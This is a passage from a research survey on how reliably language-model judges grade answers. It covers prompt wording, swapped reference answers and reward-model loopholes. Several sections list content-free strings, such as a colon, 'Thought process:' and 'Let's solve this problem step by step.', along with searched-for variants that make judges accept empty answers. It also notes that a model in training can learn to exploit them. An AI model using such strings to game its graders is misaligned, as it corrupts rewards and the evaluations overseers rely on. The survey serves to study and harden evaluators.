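Researchers sometimes tell a judge to be strict to counter its leniency. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly this can go. In the study, models used a reference solution and a marking guide to mark a computer vision exam that 570 students had taken. Two people also marked every exam, and their totals differed by an average of 2.61 points out of 35. A model's error was the distance between its total and the average of the two human totals.

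The strict version of the prompt added three sentences. They called the model a "harsh" teaching assistant, told it to give the minimum defensible score for flawed work, and told it never to give partial credit if the task did not run correctly.

With these sentences, 14 of 17 open-weight models had average errors of at least 8 points. Three of them gave almost every student zero. The last two sentences caused most of the error. When the team replaced "harsh" with "fair" but kept those two, Mistral-Small-24B was still wrong by an average of 25 points. The ban on partial credit alone made two of the three models tested stop grading.

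The ban contradicted the prompt's marking guide, which required partial credit. Some outputs gave a score of zero even though the written explanation listed the points the student had earned. Prompts for equivalence judges can also contain contradictions, as the maths prompt from Iwase and colleagues does.

The strict instruction affected the leading closed models much less, and none of them stopped grading. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 points to 4.43, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75.

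Strictness can also help. On a second exam, in machine learning, seven of the 17 open-weight models became more accurate under the strict instruction, because they had been giving too many points without it. A lenient instruction cut GPT-5.4's average error from 4.69 points to 2.69 on the first exam, where the model had been giving too few points, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second.

These error sizes come from marking exams with partial credit, so they do not carry over to yes-or-no verdicts on equivalence. But an equivalence judge also starts out either too lenient or too strict. Telling it to reject doubtful matches would help if it accepts too many wrong answers and hurt if it already rejects too many correct ones.

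### Stable averages, unstable verdicts

Changing the judge's prompt can move every system's score with little change in their ranking. *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that store information from long conversations for a model to use later. GPT-4o-mini judged the systems' answers to questions about the conversations, using prompts from three earlier projects.

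| System | MAGMA's prompt | Nemori's prompt | SimpleMem's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| Nemori | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MemoryOS | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| AMem | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| SimpleMem | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| MemSkill | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.127 |

Nemori's score varied by almost 18 points, but only the top two systems ever changed places. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the ranking is robust. That is true of the lower four systems, whose scores were far apart, but it doesn't settle which system is best, which is usually what readers most want to know. MAGMA and Nemori each came first under the prompt from their own project, and several of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed MAGMA.

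Subasic and colleagues found a less stable ranking when they compared four models on SQuAD v2, a reading comprehension test with reference answers. Across five wordings of the correctness instruction, GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third and Qwen3.6-Plus anywhere from first to last. When they compared one wording with another, 43.3% of the models' positions changed. Each ranking used only 100 answers per task, averaged over three samples. If the models were close in accuracy, a few changed verdicts could have reordered them.

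Average accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change, partly because most pairs are easy. In the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, all 60 designs gave the same verdict on 429 of the 600 answers. The 47 disputed answers accounted for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors. The wording of the prompt can change the verdict only on pairs where the judge could give either one, and this benchmark had few such pairs.

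Between the shortest and longest prompts, about 3.1% of the verdicts changed, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 points because changes in opposite directions partly cancelled out. The same can happen when the outputs are swapped.

How much the wording matters depends on how the verdicts are used. A change in wording that shifts the results by three points can't reverse a 20-point gap between two systems, but it could reverse a one-point gap. When a single verdict decides whether a student passes or a reply earns a training reward, a small average shift doesn't rule out that the wording changed that verdict.

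### What combining several wordings recovers

One remedy is to ask the same question in several wordings and combine the verdicts. Subasic and colleagues tested this on three datasets with human scores, using five wordings each. The table shows the correlation between the judges' scores and the human scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Dataset | Original instruction | Most common score | Average score | Only items with a majority score |
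|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The paper recommends the last method, which keeps only the items where more than half of the wordings give the same score. Its advantage comes partly from this selection, because only about 59% of items on the graded tasks had such a majority, and dropping the rest removes many of the hardest cases. Averaging the scores covers every item, so it is a fairer measure of what combining the wordings achieves. It raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.12. Taking the most common score helped on one dataset and hurt on the other two.

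Judging an item with five wordings takes five times as many calls as judging it with one. To reduce the number of calls, the team trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the majority, so the judge needs the other four wordings only when a mismatch seems likely. The team estimates that this method takes about two calls per item and recovers 86% of the decisions that all five wordings would give.

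The estimate of two calls looks too low for graded tasks. It assumes that the judge can stop after one call on 69% of all items, but 69% is the share of stable items that the classifier recognises. On graded tasks, the first verdict matched a majority on only 44% of items. The average is about three calls when calculated from that figure and the classifier's published error rates.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the different wordings. Subasic and colleagues did not compare their method with five runs of a single instruction, which would take the same amount of compute. At a temperature near zero, repeated runs would mostly return the same verdict and add little. At higher temperatures, they might remove some of the same noise that varying the wording does.

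Two studies disagree on whether combining different models helps more than combining wordings. In a separate test on rating the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three judges built on different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings by 35% to 37%. Varying only the amount of detail in the prompt helped less. Subasic and colleagues report that wordings contributed more to reliability than models did. The studies used different tasks and measures, so they don't settle the question. But combining wordings can't remove a bias that a model shows under all of them, such as Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency.

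Training can also make a judge less sensitive to its instructions. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 examples from the two exams, using human marks for each question. Harsh instructions had raised some models' average errors by as much as 20 points before training, but changed the errors by at most 0.32 points afterwards. This training requires a large set of human marks, and it might make the models less responsive to changes of criterion that a user wants.

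For yes-or-no verdicts, running five wordings on every pair is hard to justify. If the 94.7% match in Prompt Lottery also holds for equivalence, the other four wordings would change only about one verdict in 20. A cheaper approach is to run a second wording on a sample of pairs and have people check those whose verdict changes. This finds borderline pairs and gaps in the criterion, but it misses any pair the judge gets wrong under both wordings.

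## Does the judge follow the reference or its own belief about the right answer?

Some judges stop following the reference when it contradicts what they learned in training. When researchers replaced the reference answers to science questions with wrong ones, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The accuracy of GPT-5, released in August 2025, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

In these figures, the judge is counted as wrong whenever it departs from the reference. That is fair if the criterion is agreement with the reference, but not if it is correctness, because references can be wrong. A judge's "belief" here means the answer it gives to a question when it sees no reference.

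### One question, two references

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created conflicts between the references and the judges' beliefs. They replaced the reference answers to about 3,450 questions with wrong ones. The questions came from four sets: NQ-Open and PopQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and FreshQA (facts that change at different speeds). A random swap used another answer of the same type from the same set, such as a different person or number. A plausible swap used a believable mistake written by GPT-5. The team kept only replacements that the judges considered wrong.

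GPT-4o then wrote one candidate stating the original answer and another stating the replacement, so each question gave four pairings of reference and candidate. One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is the tiger Shere Khan, and a random swap changed it to Bing Russell, an American actor.

The table shows the correct verdict for each pairing and the verdicts that three faulty rules would give. A judge could ignore the reference and follow its own belief, accept only candidates that both match the reference and seem true, or accept any candidate that meets either condition.

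| Reference | Candidate | Correct verdict | Follow belief | Require both | Accept either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | No | No | No | No |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Yes | No | No | Yes |

All the rules give the correct verdicts when the reference is right, so a test with an accurate answer key can't distinguish between them. When the reference is wrong, a judge that follows its own belief scores 0%, and the other two faulty rules score 50%.

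### What the judges did

Lee and colleagues tested thirteen judges with a widely used grading prompt from OpenAI's SimpleQA benchmark. The prompt defines a correct answer as one that contains the important information in the reference and doesn't contradict it. The table gives results for six of the judges on SciQ with random swaps. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted each of the two candidates when the reference was wrong.

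| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, swapped reference | Accepted the matching candidate | Accepted the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 14.5% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 25.4% |
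| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o rejected about 86% of the candidates whether or not they matched the reference, so its score of 49.8% doesn't reflect random guessing. Its behavior is close to accepting an answer only if it both matches the reference and agrees with the model's own belief. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the true answer more often than the one that matched the reference, so it came closer to following its belief and scored below 50%. The small reasoning version of Qwen-3 usually accepted either answer.

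Across all thirteen judges, about 65% of the errors on these swapped references were rejections of a candidate that matched the reference. Four of the judges, including GPT-5 and both reasoning models, more often erred by accepting the true answer, which did not match the reference.

The other question sets showed the same pattern with smaller drops. Random swaps lowered GPT-4o's score on them by 27 to 37 points and GPT-5's by less than 3. Plausible swaps had a smaller effect, lowering GPT-4o's score by 22 points on SciQ and 8 to 13 points elsewhere.

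A judge can lose little accuracy when references are swapped and still be bad at following them. On SciQ, plausible swaps lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by only 9 points, but it was right on just 73% of pairs before the swaps. Even with the original references, it accepted more than half of the plausible wrong answers because it was lenient, not because the reference conflicted with its own belief.

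### Is belief the cause?

If belief causes these errors, they should be more common when the judge has more reason to believe the reference is wrong. Lee and colleagues tested this by replacing people's names with those of very famous or very obscure people, measuring fame by Wikipedia page views. Every judge lost more accuracy with the famous names. A judge is likely to have learned that Dwayne Johnson did not play the Elephant Man, but it may have learned nothing about an obscure actor.

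The losses were also larger for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. This is reassuring for benchmarks about current events, where a correct reference is most likely to contradict what a model learned in training.

Another test replaced the original reference with the judge's own answer on questions where the two differed. On NQ-Open, this almost eliminated the gap in accuracy between original and swapped references. The judges could therefore follow the grading instructions when the new reference matched their own answer.

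This result is weaker evidence than it first seems. On these questions the original reference also contradicted the judges' answers, yet they did about as well with it as when their own answers were the reference. If belief alone decided the verdicts, the original reference should have caused many errors. The judges may have been unsure of their answers, or may have recognised the original reference as right once they saw it. In one example, GPT-4o answered "secularism" where the reference was "separationism", and it could easily have accepted either.

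Judges are probably also more likely to follow a wrong reference when it looks plausible. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested judges from 2024 on hard questions in finance and maths. People edited correct references to contain an error that changed the final answer but kept the style. The judges mostly followed these references and marked correct responses as wrong, although they sometimes noticed the error and overruled the reference.

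On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' agreement with human graders fell from a kappa of 0.69 with correct references to 0.21 with the edited ones. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. The judges seem to have ignored a reference that was plainly out of place but followed one with a mistake they would have had to calculate to find. This fits the larger losses Lee and colleagues found with random swaps, many of which, like Bing Russell, make no sense as answers.

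### Do more capable judges follow the reference better?

Lee and colleagues conclude from comparisons of model size within the same family that greater capability does not solve the problem. On NQ-Open, for example, Qwen-3-30B lost 28.9 points under random swaps, while the smaller Qwen-3-4B lost only 23.7.

Their other results suggest the opposite. On SciQ, random swaps lowered GPT-4o's score by 48.7 points, GPT-4.1's by 41.1 and GPT-5's by only 2.3. The reasoning version of Qwen-3-30B lost 13.8 points, compared with 49.3 for the ordinary version. The 4B reasoning version lost 40.0, so size also helped among the reasoning models. The claim therefore holds for size in models that answer without reasoning, but not for capability in general. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in too many ways to attribute its smaller drop to reasoning alone.

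Evidence on 2026 models comes from related tasks. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, had judges rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a sentence expressed given data, some of which was false. One item dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013 instead of 1620, so a faithful sentence had to repeat the wrong year.

The judges also classified the sentences as factual, fictional or counterfactual. Kimi K3 gave the sentences it considered counterfactual an average of 4.05, compared with 3.77 from people. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the sentences it considered counterfactual slightly lower than people did, but the gap was about the same for sentences it considered factual. Believing a sentence false therefore did not make either judge stricter than a human. Kimi K3 was still slightly more generous to true data, exceeding the human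 scores by 0.35 points on factual items and 0.16 on counterfactual ones.

This test is easier than swapping references because it used little-known facts about Czechia and Slovakia. Kimi K3 labelled 44% of the factual sentences as counterfactual, so it often had no firm knowledge that could conflict with the data.

Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, studied naturally occurring conflicts, using 26 factually correct answers that a benchmark's reference-based labels had marked wrong. With only the references, judges built on 2026 models gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1. With facts retrieved from Wikipedia as well, the averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.78. Without those facts, the judges mostly followed the reference, though they may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the answers as correct.

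### When overriding the reference is right

A reference answer in MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chatbots, gives the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3) as 0. The true area is 3. A judge should accept "3" and reject "0" if the criterion is correctness, but do the reverse if it is agreement with the reference.

Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 MT-Bench references they checked were wrong or inconsistent. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of 11% for the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. References can also be incomplete. Feng and colleagues had people fact-check a sample from EVOUNA, a collection of answers to general-knowledge questions. They estimate that about 30% of the answers labeled incorrect in EVOUNA are factually correct, while only about 4% of those labeled correct are wrong.

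These figures strongly support judging correctness, but not letting a judge override references from memory. The judge's belief may also be wrong, and judges are usually much less accurate without a reference, as the maths results from Chandak and colleagues showed. A judge that silently corrects some references also makes scores harder to interpret, because the same answer from two systems can get different marks depending on which judge graded it. If the judge applies the reference consistently, people can correct the reference and regrade every system.

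Feng and colleagues offer a compromise called FactForm. It accepts an answer that matches the reference, but penalizes it if the judge spots a factual error about what the question asks. If the answer doesn't match, the verdict depends mainly on facts that the system retrieved using only the question, so the answer can't influence the search. This resembles the "accept either" rule in the Mowgli table, but uses retrieved evidence instead of the judge's own belief.

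Feng and colleagues compared FactForm with a yes-or-no judge that was given only the references, using human labels of factual correctness for 384 answers. FactForm cut the average error on correct answers from 0.198 to 0.082 but raised it on wrong answers from 0.027 to 0.073. If the judges were scored on agreement with the reference instead, some of these gains would count as mistakes.

Prompts do not always make clear whether the judge should check for agreement with the reference or for correctness. The prompt in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tells the judge to score how well an answer fits the references and to ignore its own knowledge. Under the maths prompt in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026), which handles answers that software can't compare, the judge must decide whether an answer is "scientifically correct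 and equivalent to the reference answer". If the reference is wrong, no answer can meet both conditions. In the triangle example, "3" fails because it is not equivalent to the reference, and "0" fails because it is not correct. A judge that rejected both would be following its instructions, even though the swapped-reference test counts that behaviour as a failure.

### Can the prompt settle it?

Lee and colleagues tried four changes to the prompt with GPT-4o. The table shows how many points of accuracy the model lost when the references were swapped, so lower is better.

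| Prompt | SciQ, random | NQ-Open, random | SciQ, plausible | NQ-Open, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 37.3 | 22.0 | 13.0 |
| Told to use only the reference | 34.1 | 22.5 | 20.2 | 11.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 33.3 | 26.6 | 15.6 |
| Reason before the verdict | 66.2 | 40.3 | 17.8 | 8.1 |
| Majority of several reasoned verdicts | 65.4 | 42.7 | 11.8 | 7.1 |

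The direct instruction told the model that the reference might differ from its knowledge and that it must not use outside knowledge to override the reference. This reduced the loss from random swaps by 30% to 40% on every question set but barely reduced the loss from plausible swaps. Worked examples made little difference to the loss from random swaps on SciQ and increased the loss from plausible ones.

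Asking GPT-4o to reason first helped with plausible swaps and hurt with random ones, except on PopQA, where it helped with both. The team read 50 cases where reasoning turned a correct verdict on a random swap into a wrong one. In all of them, GPT-4o overrode the reference with its own knowledge. On the Mowgli question, it noted that the candidate gave the same incorrect name as the reference, then marked the candidate incorrect. These cases show how reasoning can cause errors, but not how often it does, because the team chose only cases where it had caused one.

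The reasoning versions of Qwen-3 did better than the ordinary ones, so asking an older model to reason is a poor substitute for using one trained to reason. The prompt results come only from GPT-4o, so they don't show how well the direct instruction would work on a newer judge.

The wording of the verdicts may contribute to the problem. The standard prompt and the direct instruction both make agreement with the reference the criterion, but their labels are "correct" and "incorrect". To label Bing Russell "correct", the judge has to endorse something false. A label such as "matches" would avoid this, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it. Leaving out the question, as the maths prompt from Iwase and colleagues does, would also give the judge less reason to work out its own answer.

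A benchmark that needs both kinds of information could have the judge report separately whether the candidate matches the reference and whether the reference looks wrong. The first answer would determine the score, and people could use the second to decide which references to check.

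## Can an empty, vague or hedged answer pass as a match?

Some judges accept replies that contain no answer. In tests from 2025, Llama 3 70B accepted punctuation marks and phrases such as "Solution" as correct 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. In a later test, a model released in 2026 accepted essentially one of 14 similar strings. Vague answers are less of a danger, since judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts mostly scored them lower than plain attempts at the same questions.

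A content-free answer matches no reference, so a judge is wrong whenever it accepts one, and researchers can measure the error rate without human labels. Vague answers are harder to study because some contain part of the right answer.

### Ten answers without content

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested ten content-free answers: a blank space, a full stop, a comma, a colon, "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the Chinese, Japanese and Spanish words for "solution". They submitted each as the candidate answer to every question in five sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (harder school maths), AIME (competition maths), Multi-subject RLVR (factual and common-sense questions) and NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions).

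Under the prompt for general models, the judge had to compare only the final answer with the reference, and answer no if the solution was unclear or incomplete. The table shows how often six judges answered yes, averaged over the ten answers. The last column gives the highest rate for any one answer on any one set.

| Judge | Multi-subject | Natural-Reasoning | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | All five | Highest |
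|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 76.6% | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 62.3% | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 20.2% | 21.5% | 17.5% | 3.6% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0% | 15.2% | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 4.8% | 17.6% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 6.0% | 37.3% |

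How often a judge accepts a non-answer depends heavily on the string and the question set. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH questions but on none of the Multi-subject ones. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time and a comma only 0.3% of the time. A test with only one string or one question set could have missed this weakness in either judge.

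The same judges do well on ordinary answers. Llama 3 70B scored 92.5% on VerifyBench in this study, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human graders (kappa 0.88). Ordinary test sets consist mostly of real attempts at a question, so a judge can score well on them and still accept an answer that contains only a colon.

Blocking the ten known strings would not solve the problem, because similar strings can also pass. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short sentences and words for ones similar to the three English phrases, then tried two of the closest matches for each phrase. On GSM8K, GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." 50.0% of the time and "mental process" 16.1% of the time.

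The effect on a benchmark score is usually small, because the systems being tested rarely reply with only a colon. Blank replies can occur, for instance when a request fails. If 2% of a system's replies to GSM8K were blank, GPT-4o would accept about 36% of them, raising the score by 0.7 points. The risk is greater in training, because a model can learn to produce whatever the judge rewards. Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness this way.

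### Why a larger judge can be easier to fool

Larger judges are not reliably better at rejecting content-free answers. Zhao and colleagues compared seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The smallest accepted the fewest content-free answers, but it agreed with human graders too little to be useful as a judge (kappa of 0.10). The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, was low at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

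The researchers suggest a different explanation for each stage. The smallest model may detect only that two strings look different, and the next two may accept anything that loosely resembles the reference. The 7B and 14B models can compare answers properly. The largest models may solve the question and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the candidate. Zhao and colleagues had seen Claude Sonnet 4 do this occasionally, even though it was instructed to compare the two answers it was given.

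Suppose the question is 17 × 3, the reference is 51 and the candidate is a colon. A judge that solves the question gets 51, compares its own result rather than the colon with the reference, and answers yes.

If this explanation is right, a judge that isn't given the question should stop making the mistake. Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and reran the test.

| Question set | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
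|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

The explanation fits the results for maths well, but not those for NaturalReasoning. On that set, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the content-free answers to questions it had never seen, so most of its errors there must come from something other than solving the question.

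If self-solving explained the false positives, they should also be rarer on harder questions, where the judge's own solution is less likely to match the reference. The rates for Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o and o1 fall from GSM8K to MATH to AIME. But Llama 3 70B's rate rises from 83.4% to 89.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4's rises from 4.7% to 28.2%. Self-solving is therefore at best a partial explanation, even in maths.

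*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) reports a related mistake in General-Verifier, a small model trained to check answers. When a solution broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier invented one and approved the solution.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found much lower acceptance rates for a large judge that was not given the question. The study tested verifiers on 13 kinds of bad answer, including stray symbols and gibberish, to 471 maths problems. It gave general models only the reference and the candidate. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4% of the stray symbols. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the same model accepted a colon on 86.6% of the MATH questions when the prompt included the question and 6.8% when it did not. Huang and colleagues also told the judge to reject nonsensical answers, so the missing question may not explain the whole difference.

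Zhao and colleagues recommend leaving out the question when judging maths, but they advise caution about doing so elsewhere, because whether two answers are equivalent can depend on the question.

### Reasoning and voting

As a possible remedy, Zhao and colleagues had four judges reason step by step before giving a verdict, sampled five verdicts for each pair and took the majority. The table compares the majority verdict with a single direct verdict on the three maths sets, listed from easiest to hardest.

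| Judge | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, reasoned | MATH, direct | MATH, reasoned | AIME, direct | AIME, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 83.4% | 96.7% | 87.7% | 82.8% | 89.1% | 57.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.6% | 95.5% | 78.7% | 81.0% | 54.0% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8% | 87.6% | 22.1% | 51.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.1% | 77.9% | 85.6% | 42.5% | 82.0% | 7.9% |

Qwen2.5-7B had been one of the safer judges, but it accepted 87.6% of the content-free answers on GSM8K once it reasoned. On the two general sets, reasoning and voting helped three of the judges, most of all Qwen2.5-72B, whose acceptance rate on Multi-subject RLVR fell from 51.4% to 5.3%. Qwen2.5-7B again got worse, on both of these sets.

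With reasoning, every judge accepted more content-free answers on the easiest maths set than on any other, and the fewest on the hardest. This pattern would be expected if judges solve the questions themselves, and the Llama models did not show it when they answered directly. A judge that writes out its reasoning has room to solve an easy question, and GPT-4o's errors with swapped references showed that reasoning can lead a judge back to its own answer.

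Zhao and colleagues introduced reasoning and voting together, so their results don't show the effect of either alone. All four judges are older models that were not trained to reason at length, so the results may not apply to models that were.

Votes from different models might help more. Gupta and Joshi cite a method that combines judges while accounting for the errors they share. It neutralized two of the content-free answers, but nobody had tested it during training.

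### Training a judge to reject them

The most effective remedy was to train the judge on unfinished answers. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically restates the task without solving it. They labelled these fragments as wrong, added them to 160,000 ordinary examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. This judge accepted the ten content-free answers only 0.1% of the time on average, and 2.9% of the time in the worst case. None of the ten was among the training fragments. A 32B version accepted them 0.8% of the time on average.

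Much of this improvement probably came from the ordinary examples. Other researchers had trained the same base model on those 160,000 examples alone, and their judge had an average error rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the untrained model. The trained judges used a slightly different prompt from the untrained model, which may explain some of the gap. Adding the fragments removed about nine tenths of the remaining errors and lowered the worst-case rate from 11.5% to 2.9%.

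There is little sign that training on wrong answers made the judge too strict. Its kappa against human graders was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the judge trained without the fragments. On VerifyBench-Hard, it scored 84.4%, slightly above the other judge's 82.5%.

Training a judge on fragments does not fully protect it. Li and colleagues searched for short strings that a model is likely to write and that turn a judge's no into a yes. They then tested strings found on other models against the judge trained on fragments. At least one string fooled it on 2% to 10% of the questions, depending on the question set. Gupta and Joshi point out that Zhao and colleagues tested this judge only on fixed answers, not while another model was training against it.

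Huang and colleagues distinguish more broadly between generative verifiers, which write out reasoning before a verdict, and discriminative ones, which give the verdict directly. The table shows how often six of their verifiers accepted three kinds of bad answer.

| Verifier | Stray symbols | Gibberish | "Answer explanations" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.7% | 9.8% | 61.6% |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B (trained verifier) | 29.5% | 10.6% | 27.6% |
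| General-Verifier (trained verifier) | 5.9% | 18.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| xVerify, 3 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The two discriminative verifiers, both from the xVerify family, rejected almost all the bad answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that all the generative verifiers are highly vulnerable, although Qwen2.5-72B accepted only 1.2% of the bad answers on average across the 13 kinds. Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a specialist maths model of the same size, accepted 12.0%.

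Huang and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference. A bad answer can mislead a verifier's written reasoning, and training on right-or-wrong labels may teach a verifier to ignore superficial features.

Results for General-Verifier support the first reason. When Zhao and colleagues used its standard prompt, which asks for reasoning, it accepted a blank space on 66.8% of the MATH questions. When Li and colleagues took an immediate yes or no from it, it accepted none of the ten strings on MATH. But a direct verdict is not enough by itself, since Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B also answered directly and still accepted most of the content-free answers. The xVerify models had both a direct verdict and the right kind of training, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed.

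xVerify's resistance may also be partly due to strictness, since its models rejected many correct maths answers in the tests by Li, Li and colleagues.

### Newer judges

Li and colleagues repeated the ten-string test on several open models released in 2024 and 2025. Qwen3-30B accepted at least one of the ten strings on 79% to 98% of questions, depending on the question set, and Llama 3.3 70B did so on 33% to 99%. These rates are higher than the earlier averages partly because each question gives the judge ten chances to fail. If a judge accepted each string on an independent random 20% of questions, it would accept at least one string on 89% of them.

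The closest test to a repeat on a 2026 model had more encouraging results. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven open judges on the 471 problems from Huang and colleagues, using 14 strings that included "{" and "Thought process:". Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted essentially one of the 14. The small xVerify model accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems.

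Training a model as a verifier did not always make it better at rejecting empty answers. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B accepted "{" on 63% of the problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the model it was trained from. Huang and colleagues trained this verifier on examples of correct reasoning about real answers, so it may never have seen an empty one.

Lyu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 86% of their problems, compared with 4% to 24% on the three maths sets that Zhao and colleagues used. The model and the string were the same, so the difference must come from the prompt or the choice of problems. The good result for Qwen3.6 might therefore not hold under another prompt. The audit included no closed models, so it doesn't show whether the successors of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 still have the weakness.

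### Long, vague and self-contradicting answers

A student who doesn't know an answer is more likely to hedge than to hand in a colon. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested whether that works. GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B wrote free-text answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, first plainly in three or four sentences and then in three other ways:

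- long answers of 10 to 15 sentences
- vague answers, which could include several possibilities when the model was unsure
- self-contradicting answers, which put the most correct option first and a conflicting one near the end

One plain answer said that the wavelengths emitted by a lithium ion are one ninth of hydrogen's. The vague version said they were shorter, "often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number", without giving the factor.

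Four small judges compared each answer with the reference. All three tactics generally lowered scores, although Khatore and colleagues had expected long and vague answers to score higher. The drop was most surprising for the self-contradicting answers, because their writers could see the multiple-choice options and should have included the right answer more often. It suggests that the judges did not simply look for the reference somewhere in the text.

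The researchers also measured how often a vague answer beat the plain one. Under yes-or-no scoring, a vague answer succeeded if the judge accepted it after rejecting the same model's plain answer. Under graded scoring, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, it succeeded if it scored higher than the plain answer by any amount. The table gives the range of success rates for each judge on GPQA-Diamond, across the two writers and two types of question.

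| Judge | Success, yes or no | Success, graded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1–4% | 33–49% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4–7% | 21–35% |
| Qwen3-4B | 3–9% | 17–48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0–8% | 13–28% |

These percentages are not false positive rates, because each vague answer was a fresh attempt at the question and may have been right where the plain one was wrong. Nobody checked whether this happened. The measure also ignores cases where the judge accepted the plain answer but rejected the vague one. Suppose a judge accepts the plain answers to 60 of 100 questions. If it rejects the vague answers to 15 of those 60 but accepts the vague answers to 5 of the other 40, the success rate is 5% even though the total score has fallen from 60 to 50.

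Another limitation is that Gemma 2 2B gave some groups of GPQA-Diamond answers a perfect average score. When a judge already accepts every plain answer, a vague answer cannot score higher.

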